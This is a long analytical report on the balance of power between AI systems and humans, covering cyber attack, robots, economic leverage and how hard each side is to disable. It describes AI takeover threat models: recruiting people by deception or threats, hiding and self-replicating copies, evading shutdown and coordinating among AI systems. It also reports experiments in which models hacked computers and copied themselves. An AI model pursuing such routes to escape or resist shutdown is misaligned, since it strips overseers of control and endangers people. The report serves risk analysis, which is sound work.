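Cyber attack relies less on physical bodies than any other form of force, and it is the form researchers have tested AI on most. The tests differ in what they compare AI with.

In a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, the research institute RAND gave 157 people a set of security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use AI models, and the other half, who had similar skills, could not. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical training, but did not include expert attackers. On complete attacks, the benefit of AI was mostly too small to be statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate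 by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

This trial leaves out the most important case for fighting strength, in which the AI does the work itself. The models' safeguards also held participants back, since half of those with AI access had requests refused. An AI acting for itself might not refuse. The models were GPT-5 and others of its generation, and several stronger ones have since replaced them.

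Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), working alone. The model produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The attacks used flaws that the developers had already fixed, but the fixes had not yet reached users. The result shows how little time and money an attacker now needs once a fix is public. It is weaker evidence about finding unknown flaws, or about what an attacker could achieve after getting in.

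Developers report that their newest systems are more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Unlike most tests, this incident involved a real company, but a single incident can't show how often such an attack would succeed.

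Most of these results describe an attacker facing a fixed defence, but fighting strength depends on what the other side does. Defenders also have AI models. Technology companies pointed out in an open letter, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the same advances give defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. A model that can break into a network could also have helped the network's owner secure it beforehand, if the owner had the time and money.

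#### The weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there all along. They do not affect the newer standards that the US government has approved to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

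In July, Anthropic had published two other attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The December findings do concern systems in use, which looks like rapid progress, but outsiders can't tell how fast it was or how much the human researchers contributed, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

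This matters for estimates because a discovery of this kind can suddenly raise fighting strength without any increase in the number of copies. The effect also depends on who makes the discovery. In this case, people were running the tests and told the US government, so defenders have time to change their systems. If an AI found such a weakness and kept it secret, its strength would grow, but counting chips would not show the increase.

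#### Why most cyber operations have stayed tactical

Breaking into computers does not necessarily win a conflict. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that nearly all uses of cyber weapons have been tactical, although governments and journalists have long described the weapons as strategic, meaning that they could have broad and lasting effects on a whole country. Sulmeyer's explanation is that attackers have struggled to predict what an operation would do, have had to work through complicated rules about classified information, and have rarely been able to assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale.

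Sulmeyer expects AI to ease all three limits, but mainly the shortage of experts, which he thinks has held attackers back the most. The war in Ukraine illustrates how much this shortage can matter. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that many experts expected a sweeping Russian cyber offensive in 2022, but that cyber attacks played a fairly modest role. Sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, so they are hard to coordinate with army movements. If an attack takes 5,000 hours of work, ten people working full time would need about three months. A thousand equally skilled copies of an AI could in principle do it in five hours, if they could divide up the work and didn't have to wait for anything.

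The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* is more sceptical. It argues that automation makes cyber operations faster but also more likely to go wrong or be detected, so they will still struggle to make a strategic difference. It also argues that defenders have more to gain because AI is good at spotting unusual patterns in large amounts of data.

Both arguments concern states that use AI as a tool. An AI fighting on its own behalf would not need a security clearance, so rules about classified information would mostly stop limiting it. The effects of an attack would still be hard to predict. This might be an even bigger problem for an AI that depended on the power grids and networks it was attacking, because a mistake could shut down its own computers.

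### Machines and people to direct

An AI also needs something to act with in the physical world. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that in 2025 the world's factories made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots. Most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners.

These figures cover one year's production, but the number of machines in existence also depends on how long they last. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, so nearly all humanoids are new, and the world had probably built little more than 20,000 by the end of 2025. Drone production has been doubling every 33 months. If every drone lasted three years, about 38 million would have existed at that point. The true number could be much lower, because drones that explode on their targets are used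 only once.

Few of these machines would be much use in a fight without people. Denain and Rivière write that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms do useful work, but mostly in factories. Four-legged robots already patrol and inspect sites, and the cheapest cost about $1,600. Drones are the exception, as the war in Ukraine has shown. The production figures combine drones that need a pilot with drones that can choose a target alone, but this matters less for an AI than for an army, because the AI could be the pilot. The AI would still need access to the drone's controls, and someone to charge, arm and repair the drone.

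Robot and drone production could grow, though much more slowly than software can spread. Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. For drones, 100 to 200 million a year seems achievable. A new factory takes at least six months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Humanoids also need precision gears for their joints, and the world currently makes enough of these for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

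Wars have sped up production before. American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before demand surged in the Second World War, and by a factor of 2.8 a year afterwards. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers are in charge, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots. Someone who expects a very capable AI to direct the work would want higher estimates than theirs, though factories would still have to make the gears.

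AI systems could get physical labor more quickly by recruiting people than by building robots. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit people with money, threats, deception, or promises of good treatment later. A billion dollars would employ 20,000 people for a year at $50,000 each. That is about as many people as there were humanoid robots built by the end of 2025, and people are far more useful. Most of them could do ordinary work, such as renting a warehouse or installing equipment, without knowing who was paying them.

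Employees can also resign, talk to the police, or refuse to hurt anyone. The size of an AI's payroll is therefore a better measure of how much it could build than of how hard it could fight. An AI would gain more fighting strength by influencing someone who already commands soldiers, but an estimate would then have to include the probability that the soldiers obey.

### Whether better inputs win wars

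Even accurate figures for copies, skill and machines might not predict who would get their way. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, argues that better inputs do not reliably lead to better military results. In *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024), he points to the American military's failure to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against far weaker opponents. A strong side may fail to win because it is unwilling to use its strength or because the weaker side is willing to suffer more.

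In Lindsay's simple model, two sides bargain under the threat of war. Their settlement depends on how likely each is to win, how much a war would harm them, what each demands, and how uncertain they are about all of these. AI can affect each factor, sometimes in opposite directions. For example, a secret capability might make an AI-equipped army more likely to win, but the army can't use it to threaten anyone, since an enemy who learned of it could take countermeasures. The same is true of the cryptographic weaknesses, because people start to replace a cipher once they know it is weak.

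Force can also be less persuasive when the side using it risks none of its own people. If a government sends drones, its enemy can't tell whether it is determined or just unwilling to take losses. Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack tend to carry out more attacks on civilians. Both sides in Ukraine have drones, and he thinks this has made a war of endurance worse rather than ending it quickly. He concludes that simple scenarios of AI robot wars can probably be discounted.

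The objection is a good reason not to treat a tenfold advantage in copies as a tenfold advantage in achieving one's aims. It applies less well to an AI with its own goals, because Lindsay has in mind human governments that use AI and must decide what is worth dying for. The United States could also withdraw from Vietnam and remain a great power, whereas in a war between humans and an AI, both sides might have nowhere to withdraw to.

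How hard humans would be to defeat also depends on what the AI wants from them. If it needed billions of people to work for it, they could resist in small ways for decades, as people do under occupying armies. It would need much less cooperation if it only wanted to stop them from interfering. Karnofsky counts killing, enslaving and forcibly containing people all as defeat, but Lindsay's argument is much stronger against the enslavement scenario than against the killing one.

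Karnofsky also argues that a large enough number of skilled AI copies could acquire the physical means to fight, which software lacks on its own. Human allies could buy or rent property where copies could run beyond the reach of anyone who wanted to switch them off. From there the copies could earn money, recruit more people, develop weapons, and set up factories to build military equipment. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet, which he thinks we would be right to worry about.

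Skilled people have done each of these steps, so it is hard to call any of them impossible. But the steps take time, and the AI has to avoid being stopped during all of them. If it had a 90% chance of getting through each of five steps, its chance of completing all five would be 59%, and at 70% a step it would be 17%. Karnofsky accepts that the power to turn off servers would make things harder for the AI. His argument is most worrying if AI systems around the world act together, including those that humans rely on for defence.

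An AI might not have to take these risks. Karnofsky expects that, by default, companies and governments will put AI in charge of large numbers of vehicles, robots and weapons, because doing so is profitable or gives them an advantage over rivals. The AI would then acquire physical means by doing its job well. Denain and Rivière's production figures would show how many machines were being built, but not which ones AI controlled.

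## Economic leverage: how much each side needs the other

An AI that controlled millions of machines would still need someone to keep the power on and make spare parts. As long as people do that work, they have some leverage over the AI, even if it would beat them in a fight. Economic leverage depends on what would be lost if one side withdrew, and the share of the work each side does can be a badly misleading measure of that loss.

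### Why the share of tasks misleads

Suppose a factory makes AI chips, and each batch takes 100 one-hour tasks. AI systems do 95 of them. People do the other five, which are repairs to the machines that etch the chips, and no batch is finished until all 100 tasks are done. If the people leave and the AI can't do repairs at all, output falls to zero, even though people did only 5% of the tasks. The AI's independence from humans, θ, is therefore 0.

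Now suppose the AI learns to do repairs badly, taking five hours for a repair that takes a person one hour. Without people, each batch would take the AI systems 95 + 25 = 120 hours instead of 95, so they would make about 79% as many chips as before. The AI's new ability has therefore raised θ from 0 to 0.79. Nobody watching the factory would notice, because people would still do the repairs while they were there, and the AI's share of the tasks would stay at 95%.

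Output depends heavily on how the AI is bad at repairs. If repairs need a robot body, and there are only enough robots to put in the hours that people used to, repairs limit production and output falls to 20%. If the AI is quick but botches one repair in five, and a batch is ruined when any of its five repairs is botched, then 0.8⁵ of the batches survive, or about 33%.

The factory also depends on the AI. If the AI systems stopped and the repairers had to do all 100 tasks in the five hours per batch they now work, they would make 5% as many chips. Losing the AI would cut output by 95%, while losing the people would cut it by 100% before the AI learns to do repairs and by 21% afterwards. The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because each side makes the other more productive.

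How soon a loss takes effect also matters. A data centre stops within hours without electricity but can run for years without new chips. An AI that could keep its own power stations running would have those years to learn how to make chips.

### Cotra's removal tests

In 2026 Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, proposed measuring progress in automation by asking what would happen if either humans or AI disappeared. Her newsletter Planned Obsolescence defines three milestones for any sector of the economy.

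- Adequacy is when machines can first produce something without any people, however slowly.
- Parity is when losing the AI systems would first slow the sector down more than losing all the people.
- Supremacy is when removing the people would actually raise output, because they only get in the way.

Farming has not reached adequacy because its machines would sit idle without people, even though Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without the machines. Chess is past supremacy, since a human can draw against a computer only by deferring to another computer on every move. The chip factory went from below adequacy to beyond parity when the AI learned to do repairs, even badly, so the milestones can come very close together.

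Cotra applies the tests to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories, the companies that equip them, and power plants. When she wrote, she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if huge teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers, the agents would get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been totally shocked if they could already make some progress alone. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year.

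She expects AI production to follow once AI systems can learn physical skills from far less data than they need now. After that, reaching the milestones would mainly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough robots. She thinks AI systems that reached production supremacy could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

The production test is a better measure of leverage because an AI company that could fire all its researchers without slowing down would still have to shut down if the people who run the power grid stopped working. Research supremacy could shorten the time to production adequacy, but humans could still stop everything until AI reached that point.

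Nobody runs these tests. Cotra points out that no company would hand its research to AI as soon as AI could barely manage it, so people probably won't notice when AI reaches adequacy. A company could try a small version by leaving one project entirely to its agents for a month. But the agents would still use computers that people maintain, and a month is too short to reveal problems that build up slowly.

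### Self-sufficient AI

At the start of 2026, Cotra had defined a more demanding milestone in Planned Obsolescence, a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the machines and buildings they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply, chips and buildings to stay running. To grow, they could at first run more copies on the same hardware, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips, and build data centres and power stations.

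The definition depends on both what AI can do and what people have let it do. An AI might be clever enough to run a power station by remote control but have no robots there if the staff died. Cotra likes this feature because she expects companies to automate their own production as soon as AI can do the work. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

Humans could have a great deal of leverage even over an AI population that could survive without them. Such a population might, for example, lose 90% of its output without humans. An AI could also be dangerous before it is self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks, if it could manipulate or force them to do the work. But if it killed everyone before it was self-sufficient, it would destroy itself too.

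#### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen. They debated their forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an Asterisk magazine interview.

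Lee's main reason is that physical machines take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier, he saw delivery robots, essentially boxes on wheels, bringing lunch to university students, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots are further behind, because they lack anything like the human hand and because a robot that wears out an elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots.

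Cotra replies that today's humanoid robots may be limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful, and factories are already producing them. She also thinks that systems much more intelligent than people might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

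They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is so profitable, and expects future systems to be good at working out the rest by trial and error. When the interviewer, Clara Collier, asked about the thousands of less profitable trades further up the supply chain, Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do that work.

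Lee's point about repairs is stronger than it may look, because the number of working robots depends on how long each one lasts. If factories made 10 million humanoids a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's range for 2030, there would eventually be 50 million in use if each lasted five years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week.

But part of Lee's argument is about what firms would find profitable. If an AI wanted to be independent of humans and could gain control of the factories, it might build robots that no sensible firm would pay for. His argument is strongest if humans still decide what gets built.

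Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, much as in the chip factory. He thinks the leftover tasks will require a lot of people because they are so spread out. If a robot in a Chilean mine can do all but 1% of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%.

Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to count them and find out how fast that number is falling. If the AI needed 40 million people, it would have to win over or coerce about one person in 200 worldwide. If the number fell to 10,000, it would need only about one in 800,000, though they would have to have the right skills. Human leverage would then be very fragile, even though the AI would still stop without those people.

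### What the available figures measure

Nobody has made Cotra's count. The figures that do exist mostly describe how much work AI can do, which is easier to test.

#### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent's score is the percentage of projects for which the judges think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

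The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% in July 2026, and the score had reached 41.3% by November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the rise may come from better test conditions. For the July results, the Center gave agents up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Even so, this is very fast progress on work that people had paid for.

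The score is still a share of tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Someone also has to find the client, work out what they want, and notice when the instructions make no sense. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

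People may also be indispensable for checking AI work. In July, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge accepted 18.8% of the projects by the model Opus 4.8, while human judges accepted 8.3%, so people would have rejected more than half of the work it passed. A business that replaced its human checkers with this judge would have accepted more bad work than good, with no reliable way to tell them apart. Newer models may be better judges, but the main score does not measure that.

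Mazeika and colleagues deliberately excluded physical labour and projects that require dealing with other people from their index, which is its biggest gap as a measure of leverage. An AI could score 100% and still be unable to replace a fuse. The index therefore measures how quickly designers and animators are losing leverage, but it does not measure electricians' leverage.

#### Research tasks at OpenAI

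AI research is closer to what an AI would need to sustain itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that the company's agents had completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). OpenAI says humans are still central to its research.

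The differences in agents' success rates between tasks matter more than the average. If every new model needs inference code that agents usually can't write, the company would get stuck there however well the agents monitored training. But a low success rate may be enough if an agent can try a task many times and recognise a success. At 25% a try, ten independent tries would give about a 94% chance of at least one success. If the agents fail because none of them understands the problem, however, ten tries may be no better than one. The published percentages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

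By OpenAI's own count, its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Agents therefore did about three quarters of the work, measured in days. Losing them might cut the company's progress by less than that, because agents are cheap enough to use on experiments that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, and some of those days may have been worth little.

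Neither set of figures accounts for the work of building and maintaining the data centres that the agents depend on. Other companies make the chips, and people have to repair the cooling systems, but OpenAI's research tasks include none of this work.

#### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is the fraction of a country's income paid to workers. Unlike the other two figures, it covers the whole economy, including the people who mine quartz and repair power lines. If AI were replacing human work everywhere, we would expect the share to fall.

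However, pay reflects what one more worker adds, while leverage depends on what would happen if all of them stopped. In a simple textbook economy where output is the square root of the product of labour and machinery, workers earn exactly half of all income, but output without them is zero. The people who maintain the machines in chip factories could likewise earn a tiny fraction of a country's income even while all its AI depended on them.

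The share can also make human leverage look too large. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects people to have a lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people. If he is right, nurses, teachers and barbers may earn good money for a long time. But an AI that doesn't care about humans would lose nothing if every barber went on strike.

Cotra's count would be a better proxy than any of these. Even a rough count would require going through the supply chain site by site and asking who could stop the work by staying at home, and how long the stoppage would take to affect the AI. Mohseni likewise recommends tracking both AI's capability and how much of the labour, chips and power it needs still requires humans.

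### Who holds the leverage

Even if the AI badly needed something from humans, most humans might have no leverage over it. Mohseni proves that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up no better off than it would have been without a deal.

Suppose an AI would lose 60 units of output without electricity, and either of two countries could supply all it needs. Each country would have 10 units without a deal. If one asks for 50, the other can win the contract by asking for 49, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 10. The AI still needs the electricity, but it pays only about 10 units for something worth 60 to it. If one country would have 25 units without a deal and the other 10, the poorer one still gets no more than 25.

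Suppliers keep their leverage only if the AI can't get what they sell elsewhere. A single company might control the supply, or the two countries might agree not to undercut each other. Suppliers could then hold out for nearly 60.

The result assumes that each group can supply everything the AI needs. If each country could generate only half the electricity, the AI would need both, and neither could undercut the other. Chips are a bit like this now. Cotra says that AI companies' orders are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of their chips, and that it isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Even with competitors, a supplier of something scarce has leverage until someone builds more factories.

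So humanity's leverage may belong to a few chipmakers and power companies, and to the governments that can give them orders. This concentration also makes chips an obvious target for anyone trying to shut AI down. In an example Mohseni calculates, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays at least as well off as before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI cares nothing for humans. When the AI's independence is only 0.5, everyone else already needs its concern for humans to be at least 0.81, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (exclusive), to stay as well off as before.

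Those numbers depend heavily on the inputs. Mohseni gives the rest of the population less bargaining power than the elite and assumes that a conflict would hurt them more. If they had as much bargaining power as the elite and lost as much in a conflict, then at an independence of 0.5 they would not need the AI to care about them at all. But it seems realistic that people who are easy to replace would have less bargaining power. Mohseni compares the situation to states that hardly depend on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to them. The elite might share what it gets, but the AI's need for chips would not give the elite a reason to do so.

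### Comparative advantage

Some economists expect humans to remain useful even if AI becomes better than them at everything. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, raised the issue in July when it contrasted the rise in the Remote Labor Index with the growth of human comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do to do it.

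Suppose that in an hour an AI can complete either 100 chip designs or 20 safety inspections, while a person can complete one design or two inspections. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five designs for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only half a design. The AI therefore gains by doing only design work and trading designs for people's inspections, as long as it gives fewer than five designs per inspection. Since a person can do two inspections in an hour, an hour of their work is worth up to ten designs to the AI.

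The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that this could leave most people with well-paid jobs, because the supply of AI is limited and so its time will always be worth something. Mohseni notes that Smith made an exception for the case where energy can be turned into computing power, because starving humans to make more AI could then be profitable.

The exception could apply in this example because the inspector needs food and somewhere to live, which take land and energy. If those resources could run the AI for an extra six minutes per hour of inspection, it would make ten more designs, which is what the inspector's hour is worth. If they could run it for longer than six minutes, the AI would do better by taking the resources and doing the inspections itself. Horses could presumably still have pulled ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but most of the horses and mules in the United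 States disappeared.

Mohseni replies to Smith that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something, which may be less than the share of resources they need. If human help raised an AI's output from 97 to 100, the AI would give up at most 3% of resources to keep that help, assuming it didn't care about humans and had nothing to lose from a conflict with them. That isn't enough if humans need 5%. Humans also have to offer something that other humans wouldn't offer for less, and other humans can undercut safety inspectors too.

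Smith could still be right for a long time. His argument depends on AI being scarce, and as long as chip factories limit the supply of AI, taking a farmer's land would not produce many more chips. The argument weakens as AI gets better at turning land and energy into more AI, as Cotra's self-sufficient population would. It is also about wages, and plenty of people who earn good wages couldn't stop anything by quitting.

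### What humans would lose by switching AI off

People also depend on AI. The more they rely on it, the more they would lose by switching it off, and the less credible a threat to do so becomes.

Suppose a government suspects that the AI systems running much of its economy are planning to seize control, which it thinks would be as bad as losing ten years' output. If switching them off would cost 5% of one year's output, it should do so once it believes the chance of a takeover is above 0.5%. If its economy has come to depend on AI so much that switching off would cost a whole year's output, the chance has to be above 10%. An AI that wanted to be left alone could therefore protect itself just by being useful. (Ten years' output is surely too low a price for losing control for good, but a higher one would leave the ratio between the two cases unchanged.)

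Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure that comes close to capturing this dependence for freelance work. They calculate how much less the projects in the index would cost if clients used AI wherever it is good enough and cheaper than the professional. If AI could do 41% of the work by value for almost nothing, projects that used to cost $100 in total would cost about $59, and giving up AI would raise the bill by about 70%. That assumes the freelancers are still available at their old prices. If they have moved to other occupations, the loss would be larger and would last until people learned the skills again.

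Competition weakens an AI's leverage just as it weakens a human supplier's. A company that can switch from one model to another in an afternoon loses little by giving up the first. It would lose far more if every model stopped at once, whether because the AI systems acted together or because a government ordered a general shutdown. Anyone estimating human dependence therefore has to state how many systems they assume would stop.

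Human dependence on AI is easier to test than AI's dependence on humans. A hospital or a bank can turn off its AI systems for a day and see which work stops, much as some organisations already test their backup generators. A one-day test would miss slower problems, such as software breaking when nobody on the staff still knows how to repair it. It would also understate the effect of a national shutdown, because the hospital's suppliers would lose their AI at the same time.

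## Killability: how hard each side is to disable

Killability is how hard it is to disable the other side so that it stays off. This is harder than a temporary shutdown, such as a hospital turning off its AI for a day. For an AI, it could mean anything from cutting the power to one building to finding every copy of a file anywhere in the world. People who say that humans can always pull the plug are probably thinking of the first task, while people who say that nobody could ever get rid of a rogue AI are probably thinking of the second.

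### Stopping, removing and rebuilding

Suppose a company runs an AI on 200 chips in one data centre and keeps a backup on a hard drive in another city. Anyone who can cut the data centre's power can stop the AI in seconds. But the drive still holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training and needs to run), so the company could have it working again on rented chips by evening. If someone destroys the drive too, no copy is left, but the company still has its training data, code and staff, and could train a similar model within months unless someone also took away its chips.

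An attacker needs access to the hardware to stop a running AI system. Removing the system requires knowing where every copy is, and preventing anyone from rebuilding it requires control over chips, factories or people.

For humans, the equivalents are killing individuals, breaking institutions and causing extinction. Killing individuals rarely stops a government, because when a prime minister dies a deputy takes over. An institution can break while nearly everyone in it is still alive, as when soldiers stop obeying orders and go home. Extinction is the only one of the three that would leave nobody to rebuild.

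The two sides would recover at very different speeds. If five thousand people survived a catastrophe and their numbers grew by 2% a year, they would need about 720 years to reach eight billion. An AI with one surviving copy could return to its old numbers about as fast as idle chips could load it. But the five thousand people could live on farms without electricity, while a copy of an AI on a hard drive cannot run until somebody plugs it in.

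### Few data centres and few factories

Barnett (2026), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours halting the development of the most dangerous systems, concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided that they must. His main reason is that the hardware is so concentrated. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a small number of factories make virtually all the best chips, using equipment and memory from a handful of suppliers. Inspectors could watch those factories and make sure new chips went only to data centres they could monitor. As a last resort, countries could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the power was off.

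Preventing anyone from training a dangerous model is much easier than stopping people from running one that already exists. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on just a few. Suppose 100,000 chips disappear from official records. To train a model that needs all of them, their owners would have to put them in one place, where satellite images or electricity use might reveal them, or find a way to train across many sites. If the model already exists and each copy needs eight chips, the same chips could run 12,500 copies, each in a separate ordinary building.

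Several trends could end this favourable situation. Chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales, and governments that expect a ban might stockpile them. Even if known data centres still held 95% of all chips, the other 5% might be enough to train or run something dangerous. Researchers are also getting better at training models across separate sites. Barnett is less worried about chip factories, since new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

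The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability is also falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a threefold yearly improvement would reduce that to about 140 chips in six years, and a sixtyfold improvement to fewer than 30 in two years. With a range this wide, a government has little idea how long it has.

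Creating a dangerous model would be the hardest change to undo, even if its developer keeps it secret. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and Barnett says that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted them all. A government could therefore destroy every copy of a model and still be unable to convince a rival that it had, and if the weights had leaked to the public, the government couldn't be sure that no copies remained.

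Barnett's standard is stricter than a coalition would need in an open conflict. If a company ran a million copies of an AI and police shut down all but fifty, the remaining copies would matter mainly if they could get more chips or were good enough at AI research to design a successor that needed fewer. Barnett worries particularly about models that could design such a successor. He also thinks there may be no clear warning before it is too late, because nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much.

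### Copies that spread by themselves

A hidden copy would be more dangerous if it could find new computers without human help. Euronews (2026) reported on an experiment by Palisade Research in which AI models broke into computers, copied themselves and used the new copies to attack other machines. According to Live in the Future, the success rate was 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and about 6% for the company's leading model a year earlier. Palisade had put security flaws in the target computers, so the experiment shows that models can carry out the whole sequence, but not how often they would succeed against a computer that its owner had tried to secure.

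In August, Import AI described another laboratory study, in which about 37% of full attacks succeeded. At that rate, an AI could keep spreading if each copy got three tries before defenders removed it, because each would leave an average of 1.1 new copies. With only two tries, each would leave an average of 0.74, and the population would die out. Defenders could therefore stop the spread by reacting slightly faster.

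The most capable models would spread less easily because they are so large. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Sending a terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, and the new copy would then need a computer powerful enough to run it.

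Smaller models could avoid both problems. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves between cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. In their tests at Anthropic, small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models could complete the whole process in a simplified setting, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match them by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the objection that the experiments don't demonstrate self-replication, because they were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere.

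Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double only every few days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. If it doubled every three days, a thousand infected devices would become a million in a month, and defenders would have to clear about a fifth of the devices every day to keep the number from growing. But a million television boxes running small models might have very little fighting strength. For now, the AI systems that would be hardest to remove are much weaker than the ones that need a data centre. An estimate that assumes an AI is both as hard to remove as the small models and as skilled as the data-centre systems would describe a system that doesn't exist yet.

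The best evidence about stronger systems comes from inside the companies that build them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission in early 2026, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

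### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

If a powerful AI spread around the world, governments might consider measures they would never use against a lesser threat. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States could conceivably carry out quickly and alone. He assumed that the AI threatened human wellbeing on a huge scale and might be able to survive without human maintainers.

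#### Electromagnetic pulse

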